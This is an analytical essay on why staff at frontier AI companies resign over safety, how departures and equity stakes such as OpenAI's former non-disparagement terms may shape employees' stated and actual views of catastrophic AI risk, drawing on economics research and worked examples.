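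To tell these changes apart, somebody would need to ask the same employees the same anonymous questions every few months: how likely rapid progress is, how dangerous AI would be if progress were rapid or slow, and whether they would state these views under their own names. A startling new model should mostly affect the first answer, an accident the second, and a chief executive's signature on a letter the third. Companies could learn even more by sending each internal report of a near miss to half their teams, chosen at random, a week before the others. A short survey during that week would show how the report had changed people's views.

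Outsiders can't do that, but they have one baseline from just before the July disclosure. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey on catastrophic risk, which closed on 10 June, collected separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress. Asking the same panel those questions again would show whether its members now think AI is more dangerous at the same pace of progress, though only a handful of them work at frontier companies.

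## Why do people leave over safety, and what do departures show?

Few of the well-known people who left AI companies over safety said they had come to see AI as more dangerous. More often they had stopped trusting their employer to handle the danger, or wanted to talk about it freely. Their resignations are good evidence of conflict inside the companies but poor evidence of how most staff see the risk. Departures can also make a company's workforce less worried on average without changing anyone's mind.

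### What the leavers said

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about risk. According to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he told the New York Times that he had thought general AI was decades away but now expected it sooner. He had no quarrel with Google, which he said had acted very responsibly.

The departures from OpenAI a year later were less friendly. In July 2023 the company had set up a "Superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Both men resigned in the same week of May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities. Sutskever wrote that he expected OpenAI to succeed in making AGI "both safe and beneficial", according to Goldman and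 Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most valuable work as well as people can.)

Sutskever had voted to remove Sam Altman six months before he left, and OpenAI was making departing employees sign non-disparagement agreements at the time, so his farewell may not have been candid. But he didn't give safety as his reason for leaving, so anyone who calls his departure a safety resignation is inferring it.

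Daniel Kokotajlo, now a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, quit OpenAI's governance team in April 2024. He told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI" (quoted in Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). That August he said that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety researchers had left within months. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) lists some of them, including the co-founder John Schulman. But Schulman said he was leaving for Anthropic to concentrate on alignment, not because OpenAI had failed to support it. Kokotajlo said he couldn't speak for everyone's reasons.

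Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left in October 2024. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that he wanted to publish more freely and to be less biased, because it is hard to be impartial about an organisation while working there. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier company was ready for AGI. OpenAI disbanded his team. Rosie Campbell, who also worked on readiness, testified in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the company's mission to benefit humanity had attracted her, Piedmont Exedra reported. She also testified that about half her team left.

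Mrinank Sharma, who worked on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". He was worried about AI, biological weapons and the state of the world, and planned to write and study poetry. His resignation is hard to read as a verdict on Anthropic's models. By contrast, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed.

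### The promised computing power

Leike's complaint is easier to check than most because OpenAI had publicly promised a specific amount of compute, the processing power needed to train and run models. When it announced the Superalignment team, it committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Alignment researchers need a lot of compute to experiment on large models.

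Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to that. OpenAI set its computing budget every quarter, and teams could ask for extra chips in between. Managers routinely turned down Superalignment's requests, even though the team was far below 20%. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker in 2026 put the team's actual share at about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

Whether this broke the promise depends on when the compute was due, and OpenAI never set a schedule. Suppose it had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023. One of Kahn's sources said the team didn't know whether to expect the equivalent of 20 units every year, 5 units every year, or 1 or 2 units a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth. A team that got 1 unit in its first year would be 95% short under the first schedule, 80% short under the second, and roughly on track under the third.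 OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months and reassigned the remaining 25 or so people. The third schedule might justify the small first-year budget, but not closing the team before the rest was due, unless OpenAI gave the compute to similar work elsewhere.

Kahn's sources disagreed about the cause of the shortage. Five said it got worse after the failed attempt to remove Altman, when Sutskever, the team's only member with enough influence to argue for its budget, stopped coming to work. That would mean alignment research suffered from a power struggle. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. If so, the company had never given the research the priority it advertised.

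Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and wrote that safety work had to keep up with the stakes. They favoured testing the models then in development over theoretical work on much more powerful future ones. That view of research is defensible, but it differs from the plan OpenAI had announced the previous summer.

A researcher could resign over such a dispute without raising her p(doom) if she decides the company won't do what she already thought the danger required.

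### Jacob Coxon

Coxon, who was 27, researched pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of making a language model, rather than safety. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, but only four months of that at Anthropic, or six weeks according to some critics. In July 2026 he signed "Pacing the Frontier". On 8 September he resigned in seven posts on X. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that his first Anthropic shares would have vested two months later.

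Coxon wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". He said that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "no other human activity poses this level of danger". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post about the thread, quotes his suggestion that the solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He also thought the final stage of AI development shouldn't be "launched from a private company's Slack". He asked other researchers to consider using the moment "to call for different conditions", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

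As The Next Web pointed out, Coxon said the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, not that it was fake. He had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, and he revealed no particular misconduct, although the headline on Mills's article calls him a whistleblower. He was predicting where the race would lead, and objecting that private companies had no right to impose the outcome on everyone else.

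Three colleagues still at Anthropic backed him publicly. Evan Hubinger wrote "Jacob is correct here" and added that Anthropic was trying its best, Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported. Joe Benton, another safety researcher, called the account "broadly accurate". Samuel Marks agreed, and wrote that researchers can't yet align AI reliably and have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", according to Nolan. The three are well placed to confirm that people at Anthropic hold such fears, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the fears are justified, because colleagues' opinions aren't independent.

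Some observers found the support worse than the resignation. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport called the replies from serving staff more shocking than Coxon's own posts. Dario Amodei told CNN that he mostly agreed with Coxon, but the day before, he had published an essay saying that pacing AI "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". As paddo notes, Amodei and Coxon agreed about the danger but disagreed about what to do.

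Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days. Leike's had drawn about 6 million and Sharma's about 1 million. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", while Bernie Sanders, on the left, was already preparing a bill to pause AI development. Paddo thinks the posts spread because current staff confirmed them. Lichtenberg points out that Americans had also turned against data centres since February, which made them more willing to listen. He also suggests an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. Sceptics noticed that the Wall Street Journal had published an interview 18 minutes before the thread appeared, so Coxon had clearly planned the publicity, as anyone with a warning to spread might. A cascade can amplify a true claim as easily as a false one, so the number of views isn't evidence either way about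 the danger.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

Coxon and Hubinger gave similar accounts of the danger, but one left and the other stayed. The economist Albert Hirschman described this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or try to change it by complaining (voice). Loyalty makes them slower to leave, which gives complaints more time to work. The possibility of exit can also strengthen voice, because a manager has more reason to listen to someone who might leave.

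Hirschman got the idea from the Nigerian railways, which ran badly even though lorries were taking their customers. The state covered the railways' losses, so losing customers put little pressure on managers to improve. The customers who switched were also the ones who cared most about good service and would have complained the loudest, so their leaving spared the managers those complaints. A frontier company with plenty of money and applicants may be in a similar position when a worried researcher resigns.

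Leaving also solves less for an AI researcher than for a car buyer who switches brands. The car buyer is rid of the problem, but someone who quits Anthropic would be just as exposed as before if Anthropic lost control of a model. Hirschman saw that this could keep people in an organisation too long. The worse the organisation gets, the more harm they imagine it doing without them, and the more important it seems to stay. He had in mind American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign. The race argument can have the same effect on an employee who thinks her company is becoming reckless, because each new sign of recklessness makes her presence seem more necessary.

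Hirschman, drawing on the historian James Thomson, noted that colleagues also gave those officials the role of official dissenter. President Johnson reportedly greeted one adviser as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Everyone could feel that they had heard the other side, and because they knew what the dissenter would say, they could discount it in advance. A company with many openly worried safety researchers could treat their concerns in much the same way.

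Hirschman thought people in this position should leave noisily and continue the argument from outside. Leike and Coxon both did this, and addressed the colleagues they were leaving. Leike told OpenAI's staff that he was counting on them to "ship" the cultural change the company needed. A quiet departure like Sutskever's removes a critic from the company without putting any pressure on the people who remain.

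### What exit does to those who remain

Suppose a company has 100 employees, 30 of them worried about catastrophe. Each year 30% of the worried employees leave, along with 10% of the others. The company replaces everyone who leaves, and 20% of the replacements are worried.

In the first year, 9 worried employees and 7 others leave. About 3 of the 16 replacements are worried, so the number of worried employees falls from 30 to 24. In the second year, about 7 worried employees leave and 3 join, which reduces the number to 20. A survey would show that the number of worried employees had fallen by a third in two years, and the company might present this as growing confidence in its safeguards, although nobody had changed their mind. If the same rates continued, the number would eventually settle at about 8.

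But frontier companies are growing fast, and growth reduces the effect of departures. The table shows the share of employees who are worried after two years if the company stays the same size or doubles every year. In each case, 30% of employees are worried at the start, 20% of new recruits are worried, and 10% of employees who aren't worried leave each year.

| | Worried staff leave at 30% a year | Worried staff leave at 10% a year |
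|---|---|---|
| Headcount stays at 100 | 20% | 28% |
| Headcount doubles every year | 19% | 22% |

In the company that stays the same size, most of the fall happens because worried people leave faster than the rest. In the company that doubles, most of the fall would have happened even if they didn't, because the recruits are less worried than the people already there. Anthropic has grown even faster, so if its staff have become less worried on average, hiring is a more likely cause than resignations.

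The worried employees who stay also have fewer colleagues who share their concern. If one of them works with five colleagues picked at random, the chance that at least one is also worried is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, when 30% of staff are worried. The chance falls to 67% when 20% of staff are worried, and to 34% when 8% are. This isolation gives each of them more reason to keep quiet. Kokotajlo told Goldman that the majority's opinion shapes what counts as a reasonable view inside a company.

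But a departure can also prompt other employees to speak up. Hubinger, Benton and Marks did so because Coxon had left, and other employees who had kept quiet then knew that three of their colleagues agreed with him.

### How many would have left anyway?

People often leave technology companies for better pay, a new project or a shorter commute. Showing that worry about safety drives people out would require comparing how often worried staff leave with how often other staff do. No frontier company seems to publish these figures.

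SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through online profiles, estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. OpenAI's figure is equivalent to losing about 18% of recruits a year, for any reason. At that rate, a group of 30 people would lose about 4 in eight months.

According to Kokotajlo, OpenAI's AGI safety staff fell from about 30 to about 16 during the first eight months of 2024. They probably did leave unusually fast that year, since losing 14 people when one would expect to lose 4 is very unlikely to be chance, even if his count is off by a few. But the company had closed the Superalignment team in May, and many people would leave any team whose project had just been cancelled. It would be fairer to compare them with another group that OpenAI closed, such as its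 robotics team, but those numbers don't seem to be public. Kokotajlo described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up", which could cover many reasons for leaving, from moral objection to boredom.

On the first day, 533 people at Anthropic signed "Pacing the Frontier". If they left at the rate SignalFire estimated for the company's recruits, about 20 would go within four months for all sorts of reasons. Some may also leave over safety and tell only their friends, so Coxon's famous resignation can't show whether worried employees leave more often than others.

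A company could get a much better answer by having an outside researcher survey its staff about risk and check a year later who had left. The researcher, not the company, would have to keep the record of who gave which answers.

### Should worried staff leave?

A month after Coxon resigned, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio called on other safety-minded employees to leave too, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent years writing about AI risk for a large charitable funder, had made the opposite choice. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he explained that he was joining the company to help shape the character of its Claude models. He thought that AI had a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future and that no company, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence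 safely. Coxon could have endorsed both views, but Carlsmith expected to do more good inside the company than outside it.

Much of the disagreement depends on what happens after someone leaves. If an alignment researcher quits and the company hires somebody nearly as good, her exit changes little, apart from whatever she can now say in public. If the replacement is much worse or less careful, the models may become more dangerous. Coxon's job, by contrast, was to make models more capable, so a worse replacement would slow the company slightly, which is what he wanted. The case for leaving is therefore stronger for capabilities staff than for safety staff, even if they are equally worried.

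Bengio, however, was addressing many people at once, and a company can't replace 200 experienced alignment researchers as easily as one. If they all left, it would have to slow down or carry on with much weaker safety work. If it slowed down, the mass exit would have achieved more than most of the leavers could have by staying, but if it carried on, they would have made things worse. OpenAI's experience in 2024 isn't encouraging, since it lost nearly half its AGI safety staff and kept releasing more capable models. But those people left one or two at a time, when far fewer outsiders were paying attention.

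A call like Bengio's would also probably persuade only the most worried employees to leave. The company would then lose the staff most likely to object to a dangerous decision, as in the attrition example, but too few people would leave to force a slowdown.

Someone who leaves, even alone, can criticise the company without worrying what her manager will think, and listeners have less reason to suspect her motives. This independence was part of Brundage's case for leaving. But someone who leaves can no longer see unreleased models, and her knowledge of the company soon goes out of date.

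Joining and staying are also separate decisions. Kokotajlo told Goldman that he didn't regret joining OpenAI, where he had learned useful things and probably made a positive difference, but that he regretted not leaving sooner. He had already considered leaving before the attempt to remove Altman. Someone who joins a company to make it safer could guard against the same regret by writing down, before her first day, what would make her resign, and giving a copy to a friend outside the company.

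## Does a financial stake bend judgement of risk?

Money can change both what employees say about risk and what they believe. The evidence about speech is fairly direct. Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing staff that they would lose their shares unless they signed an agreement not to disparage the company. The evidence about belief, which comes mostly from mortgage bankers and from Google in the 2000s, suggests that people whose pay depends on a business are often sincerely too optimistic about it. Nobody seems to have measured whether shares make AI company employees less worried about catastrophe. If they do bend employees' judgement, they probably affect views on whether their own company should keep building AI more than views on how dangerous AI is.

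### What the shares are worth

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company had raised $81.3 billion, a record for an initial public offering (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), and was valued at $1.5 trillion when trading began (Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026). Investors in the offering paid $83 a share, and trading opened at $111.50 (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). The price closed at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). An employee with 20,000 shares would have held shares worth $1.66 million at the offer price, $2.23 million at the open and about $1.94 million at the close. Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day (Dina, *‘An important barometer for investors’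 AI appetite’*, 2026), so most of that money stayed tied to the company.

OpenAI, which is still private, bought $7 billion of shares from its staff in August 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). Staff had sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, at a valuation of $500 billion, and $1.5 billion in 2024. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that the company is now seeking up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had wanted $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors were less interested than it had hoped.

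The largest individual stakes are worth billions of dollars. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified in May 2026 that his was worth more than $20 billion, according to *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*.

OpenAI used to make new recruits wait a year before any of their shares vested. It cut the wait to six months in April 2025 and told staff that December that it was ending it altogether, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). The stated aim was to encourage new employees to take risks. The change also lets a recruit who is alarmed by what she sees in her first months leave with some shares. At Anthropic the wait was still six months when Jacob Coxon resigned.

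### How OpenAI tied shares to silence

An employee who resigned from OpenAI in early 2024 got a letter giving her 60 days to sign a release if she wanted to keep her vested units, as OpenAI's shares were then called. The release, a standard form (OpenAI, 2024), offered her nothing beyond the units she had already earned.

She gave up all legal claims against OpenAI and promised to keep the terms secret "now and forever", except from her lawyer, accountant, tax adviser and immediate family. She also promised not to make disparaging or derogatory statements to anyone in a way likely to harm the company's reputation. If OpenAI established that she had broken these promises, it could take back the units and make her pay its legal fees.

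The form let former staff give information to government agencies, but that was little help to someone worried about catastrophic risk. Regulators act when a company breaks the law, and in 2024 a company could legally train a model that its own researchers thought it couldn't control. Journalists, politicians and other researchers most needed to hear such worries.

Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox in May 2024. In the passage Willison quotes, she wrote that the ban on criticism lasted for life, that even admitting the agreement existed would violate it, and that the equity at stake was probably worth millions of dollars. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he hadn't known about the provision but should have, and called it one of the few times he'd been "genuinely embarrassed" running the company, according to *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive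 Tactics Toward Former Employees*. On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. It also released most of them from their promise not to disparage the company, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

OpenAI's threat may have kept former employees quiet even though the company never carried it out. If a former employee had $2 million in vested units and saw a 5% chance that the company would enforce the agreement, one critical interview would have cost her $100,000 on average. Few people would pay that much to give an interview. So if someone left OpenAI before May 2024 and said nothing, we can infer very little about whether they were happy with its approach to safety.

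Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign. He wrote at the time that the equity he was giving up came to about 85% of his family's net worth. He wanted to be able to criticise the company later, though he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say or whether the sacrifice was worth it. OpenAI's message of 23 May covered people who hadn't signed, so he presumably kept his equity. But he expected to lose it when he refused, which is good evidence that he was sincere.

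Coxon left Anthropic two months before his first shares would have vested, so he lost them by leaving, regardless of what he said afterwards. He told Mills that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns equity in OpenAI and could profit from damaging its main rival, though the temporary ban he suggested would presumably hurt OpenAI's value too.

OpenAI may not be the only AI company to have paid for silence. One member of the AI safety community, citing private information, wrote that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a lot of money for a secret promise never to speak badly of the company, though without threatening vested equity. This claim is much harder to check than OpenAI's agreement, which is now public.

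Even without such agreements, employees who speak out can lose their unvested shares by being fired. A private company also decides when staff may sell their shares, which gives anyone who holds them a reason to stay on good terms with it. The company has less control over sales once it is listed on a stock market.

### Why a false belief can be cheap

An employee can keep quiet to protect her shares without changing her mind about the risk. Economists have also tried to explain why people might come to believe whatever suits them. In 1982 George Akerlof and William Dickens published a model of workers in dangerous industries. As FEE's *Cognitive Dissonance Explains Certain Economic Behaviors* summarises it, high wages attract workers to hazardous jobs, and the workers then persuade themselves that the jobs are safe and don't buy safety equipment when it becomes available.

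For these workers, being afraid at work every day is unpleasant, and believing that the job is safe makes the fear go away. The false belief does harm later, when it leads to a bad decision such as not buying safety equipment. If that harm seems small or distant, the worker is better off, at least for now, with the false belief.

There is evidence against a strong version of this theory. *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling* (Viscusi and O'Connor, 1984) cites an earlier finding by Viscusi that workers in more dangerous industries saw their jobs as more dangerous, and that those who saw a risk were paid extra for it. So people don't generally talk themselves out of all fear, but they could still underestimate the risk. If workers facing yearly risks of 1% and 4% believed them to be 0.5% and 2%, their estimates would rise in proportion to the real risks but would still be half as high as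 they should be.

An AI company employee may gain very little personally from judging the risk accurately. Suppose she has a 10% chance of being killed by AI, values her life at $10 million, and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting the disaster by judging the risk correctly. Accuracy is then worth 0.1 × $10,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = $10 to her. If an accurate belief would lead her to resign and give up $2 million in shares, she has a much stronger interest in being wrong. Brockman has far more influence, but even if his judgement had a 1 in 10 chance of averting the disaster, accuracy would be worth $100,000 to him by the same calculation, compared with a stake of more than $20 billion.

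The result depends heavily on the assumption that she cares only about herself. If she also values the lives of the other 8 billion people alive, even at only 1/40,000 of her own each, the benefit of accuracy reaches $2 million. Most people care about strangers more than that, at least when they think about it. So the example shows that self-interest alone gives employees almost no reason to be careful, not that they will deceive themselves. Any care they take has to come from conscience, curiosity or professional pride.

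Believing that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone does not cost an employee the $2 million unless they also resign.

### When denial spreads

Colleagues may not correct each other's self-deception, and *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) uses an economic model to show why. In the model, everyone in a group receives the same news about a shared project. If the news is bad, each person can accept it and stop putting in effort, or deny it and carry on. Denial lets people enjoy looking forward to success, but they waste effort on a project that isn't worth it.

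What a person gets out of a project depends partly on what her colleagues do, so their denial can make her own either less or more likely. Some projects are still mildly useful after bad news, such as a bank's ordinary mortgages in a weak recession. If her colleagues keep working on those out of misplaced optimism, she benefits, and the truth is easier to face. But when carrying on is destructive, the more her colleagues ignore the warning, the worse the truth becomes, and the more tempted she is to ignore it too. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion".

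He also worked out when this effect is strong enough for a whole group to get stuck. Let q be the chance of good news, and let θ_H and θ_L be the project's value after good and bad news, where θ_L is below zero. Let 1 − α be the share of each person's outcome that depends on other people's actions. The condition is:

(1 − q)(θ_H − θ_L) < (1 − α)(−θ_L)

The left side measures how tempting denial would be if colleagues had no effect on her. The right side is the harm that deluded colleagues do to her, which she can avoid thinking about if she joins them in denial. When the condition holds, and people care about hope and dread to a certain intermediate degree, the same group with the same bad news can settle into either realism or denial, and in both cases nobody gains by being the only one to think differently.

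For example, a project might have an 80% chance of good news and be worth 10 after good news and −5 after bad. The left side is then 0.2 × 15 = 3. If 90% of each person's outcome depends on colleagues, the right side is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so either collective denial or realism can sustain itself. If only half depends on colleagues, the right side is 2.5 and the condition fails. People who care enough about hope might still deny bad news, but they would do so whatever their colleagues thought.

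Bénabou concludes that collective delusion is most likely around complex new technologies that are usually profitable but carry a small chance of disaster, and in groups whose members share a common fate and can't easily leave. Both descriptions fit a frontier AI company whose staff have years of unvested shares. His examples are from finance. Enron's employees had on average 58% of their pension portfolios in company stock, and most never moved it, although they could have at nearly any point. Employees of the investment bank Bear Stearns held 30% of the bank's stock until the last day.

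A stock market listing lets AI staff sell shares, which should make them less dependent on their colleagues' judgement. It does not reduce their exposure to a catastrophe, which they share with everyone else. Bénabou gives global warming as an example of a whole society sharing a fate in this way, so his theory would predict some denial about AI among the general public too.

The model also implies that staff take their beliefs from their leaders, because a manager's mistakes hurt subordinates more than their mistakes hurt the manager. If so, Anthropic's staff should be fairly realistic about danger as long as Dario Amodei is. They would also tend to share any mistaken belief he has about how to respond to that danger.

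These arguments are theoretical. Bénabou wrote that no one had yet formally studied motivated thinking across a whole firm, and he relied on case studies and experiments with individuals. In one experiment he cites, people were assigned to buy or sell at a future price and asked to predict it. Their predictions leaned towards the price that would make them money, even though they were also paid for accuracy. Because the roles were assigned, this cannot be explained by people choosing the side that suited their predictions.

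### The bankers who bought second homes

The American housing crash of 2007 to 2009 is closer to a real test. The bankers who packaged mortgages into securities had good access to information about the housing market, and their bonuses depended on the market continuing to rise. After the crash, many people assumed that the bankers had known it was coming and sold the securities anyway.

Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, checked this by tracing the bankers' own home purchases and sales through public records. They sampled mid-level managers from the attendance list of the industry's largest conference in 2006. For comparison, they also traced the transactions of stock analysts who didn't cover housebuilders and lawyers who didn't specialise in property. The analysts worked at similar firms and presumably had similar bonuses to spend.

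Between 2004 and 2006 the managers increased their exposure to housing, mainly by buying second homes and moving into more expensive houses. If they had expected a crash, they should have sold homes before it, or at least avoided buying more. They increased their exposure more than the analysts and lawyers did, and the difference was greater in Southern California, where the bubble was bigger, than around New York. Their homes then performed significantly worse as investments than those of the other two groups.

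People don't buy second homes to mislead investors, so these managers probably believed that prices would hold up. The study is therefore good evidence against the idea that insiders generally know the truth and hide it, but weaker evidence that pay caused the managers' optimism. People who already liked the housing market may have been more likely to go into mortgage securities, and colleagues may have misled each other. Cheng and colleagues also point out that someone who sensibly used all the available information might still have missed the bubble. They add that they couldn't see whether the managers had protected themselves in other ways, such as by betting against housing stocks.

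It would be hard to run the same test on AI staff. An employee who puts the chance of extinction by 2040 at 20% still has an 80% chance of needing a pension, so it makes sense for her to save nearly as much as anyone else. It would also be hard to infer her view of the risk from whether she sells her shares. In an earlier share sale, Anthropic's staff sold less than the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors had reportedly wanted to buy, and 金融界 suggests that some were waiting for a better price after the listing. That shows confidence in the share price, which can rise even if AI becomes more dangerous.

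### What the share price did to forecasts at Google

Google's experience is more directly relevant to shares, because its staff made forecasts while the share price moved. From April 2005, the company let employees bet play money, called Goobles, on questions such as whether a project would finish on time or how many people would use Gmail. Each quarter they could exchange Goobles for raffle tickets, but the prizes came to only about $25 to $100 per active trader. If a contract paid one Gooble when an event happened and traded at 0.46, its price implied a 46% chance of the event.

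*Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) analysed two and a half years of these bets, by 1,463 employees. Prices were reasonably accurate overall, but about 10 percentage points too high for outcomes that would be good for Google. In questions with two possible answers, the one that was good for Google traded at 46% on average but came true only about 20% of the time. The bias appeared in questions about things that staff had most control over, such as whether projects would finish on time and whether offices would open, but not in questions about demand for products or news from outside the company.

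That pattern might worry anyone who relies on a company's own judgement of its safeguards, because judging whether a safeguard will work on time is much more like judging a project deadline than judging outside news.

The optimism also rose with the share price. After a day on which Google's shares returned 2% more than usual, the bias was 4.4 points larger, and the effect faded after about a day. It's unlikely that so many projects really became more promising one day and less promising the next. New recruits were more optimistic than longer-serving staff, and the bias shrank as people gained experience. Employees also tended to bet the same way as colleagues sitting within a few feet of them, and office moves showed that sitting together caused this, rather than similar people choosing to sit together.

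*Stock Compensation and Employee Attention*, a later paper by Cowgill and Zitzewitz, looked at how Google's share price affected its staff more generally. Employees were happier with their jobs on days when the price rose, and the effect was bigger for those with larger grants of shares and options. Those employees weren't more sensitive to the stock market as a whole. But Google hadn't handed out shares at random, so Cowgill and Zitzewitz couldn't rule out that people with larger grants differed in other ways.

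On days when the share price rose, staff scored job candidates and colleagues' ideas slightly more harshly, so a rising price didn't make them more lenient about everything. We therefore shouldn't assume that a safety reviewer at Anthropic will approve a model because the shares went up that morning.

This optimism may not be universal, either. *Corporate prediction markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2010) compared Google with Ford and another large company, and found that Google's optimism was the most notable flaw in any of the three markets. The Google results are still the best evidence that a share price can shift employees' forecasts, because daily price changes are hard to predict and so can't reflect who chose to work there. But the forecasts were about deadlines and product launches, and the effect lasted only a day or two, so the results are weak evidence about settled opinions on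 human extinction.

Anthropic could now repeat the study on a more important subject. Its shares trade every day, and it could ask staff each week to forecast, for example, whether an unreleased model will pass a particular safety test. If the forecasts rose and fell with the share price, the company would know that its employees' confidence in its models partly reflected how wealthy they felt.

### Do the biggest shareholders worry least?

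The employees with the most shares don't seem to give the lowest estimates of risk, as would be expected if shares simply made people less worried. Senior staff usually own more shares, and Samuel Marks thinks that concern rises with seniority. Amodei and Evan Hubinger have both given estimates above 10%.

This is evidence against the simple theory, but weaker than it might seem. Amodei and many early employees joined or founded Anthropic because they were worried, so their views should be compared with how worried they would be if they owned nothing. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%, but would say 40% without a stake, is biased towards optimism and still sounds alarming. Wealth also makes people freer to say what they think. An executive with $50 million in vested shares can take a loss much more easily than a recruit with a mortgage and $2 million still to vest, so the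 recruit's judgement is probably under more pressure, even though she owns far less. And if talk of extinction works as marketing, as some critics suspect, shareholders can be alarmed without hurting the value of their shares.

A better explanation may be that p(doom) is the wrong place to look for the bias. Different beliefs about AI give an employee reasons to do very different things:

| Belief | What it gives her reason to do | Effect on her shares |
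|---|---|---|
| AI could kill everyone | Nothing in particular | Probably little |
| Less careful rivals would lead if her company stopped | Stay and keep building | They keep vesting |
| Governments should slow every company down | Sign letters, support new laws | They may fall if the laws pass |
| Her company should stop now, whatever rivals do | Push for a halt, or resign | She could lose most of their value |

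Motivated reasoning should mainly make employees less likely to conclude that their company ought to stop. They can hold almost any view of the danger and still avoid that conclusion, as long as they also accept the race argument, which is that competitors would carry on if their company stopped.

The race argument is also easy to distort, because it depends on quantities that nobody can measure. In the earlier example, a careful company cuts the risk of catastrophe from 25% to 22% by continuing. If the extra competition adds 4 points, continuing brings the total to 26%, and the company should stop. An employee who thinks it adds only 2 points gets 24% and concludes that the company should continue. Her p(doom) is only 2 points too low, an error too small for a survey to detect, but it gives her the wrong answer about whether the company should continue, which is the question that matters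 for her job.

Statements by staff and executives fit this account reasonably well. Amodei and Coxon disagreed about what to do, not about the danger, and the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" didn't ask their own companies to stop. Nolan reports that executives at both OpenAI and Anthropic have argued that safety and capability don't inherently conflict, since more powerful models also seem better at doing what users intend most of the time. The companies would benefit if that were true. Nolan adds that when those models do go wrong, the consequences can be more severe.

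The same pattern would appear if the race argument were correct and staff had accepted it on its merits. To tell whether a financial stake influenced their judgement, we would need to compare people who have different stakes but are otherwise similar.

Changes in valuation could provide such a comparison. OpenAI's value rose by 70% between October 2025 and August 2026, so someone who joined just before the rise will have made much more on the same initial grant than someone who joined just after it. Two groups of engineers might have similar jobs, start a few months apart and give similar answers about danger. If the richer group was more confident that OpenAI should keep going, their shares would be the most likely reason. It would also help to include Google DeepMind's staff, who have less to lose if frontier AI slows down because they are paid in shares of a company that makes most of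 its money from advertising. If a financial stake makes the race argument persuasive, they should find it less persuasive than Anthropic's staff do.

### Would giving the shares away help?

Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. OpenAI allowed rounds of equity donations in 2021 and 2022 but then stopped, and employees who wanted to donate complained in Slack threads and at company meetings, according to *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity*. The company has since relented, the journalist Hayden Field reported in *OpenAI Allows Employees to Donate Equity to Charity After Policy Change*. Employees who were given six-figure grants in 2019 could now donate millions of dollars.

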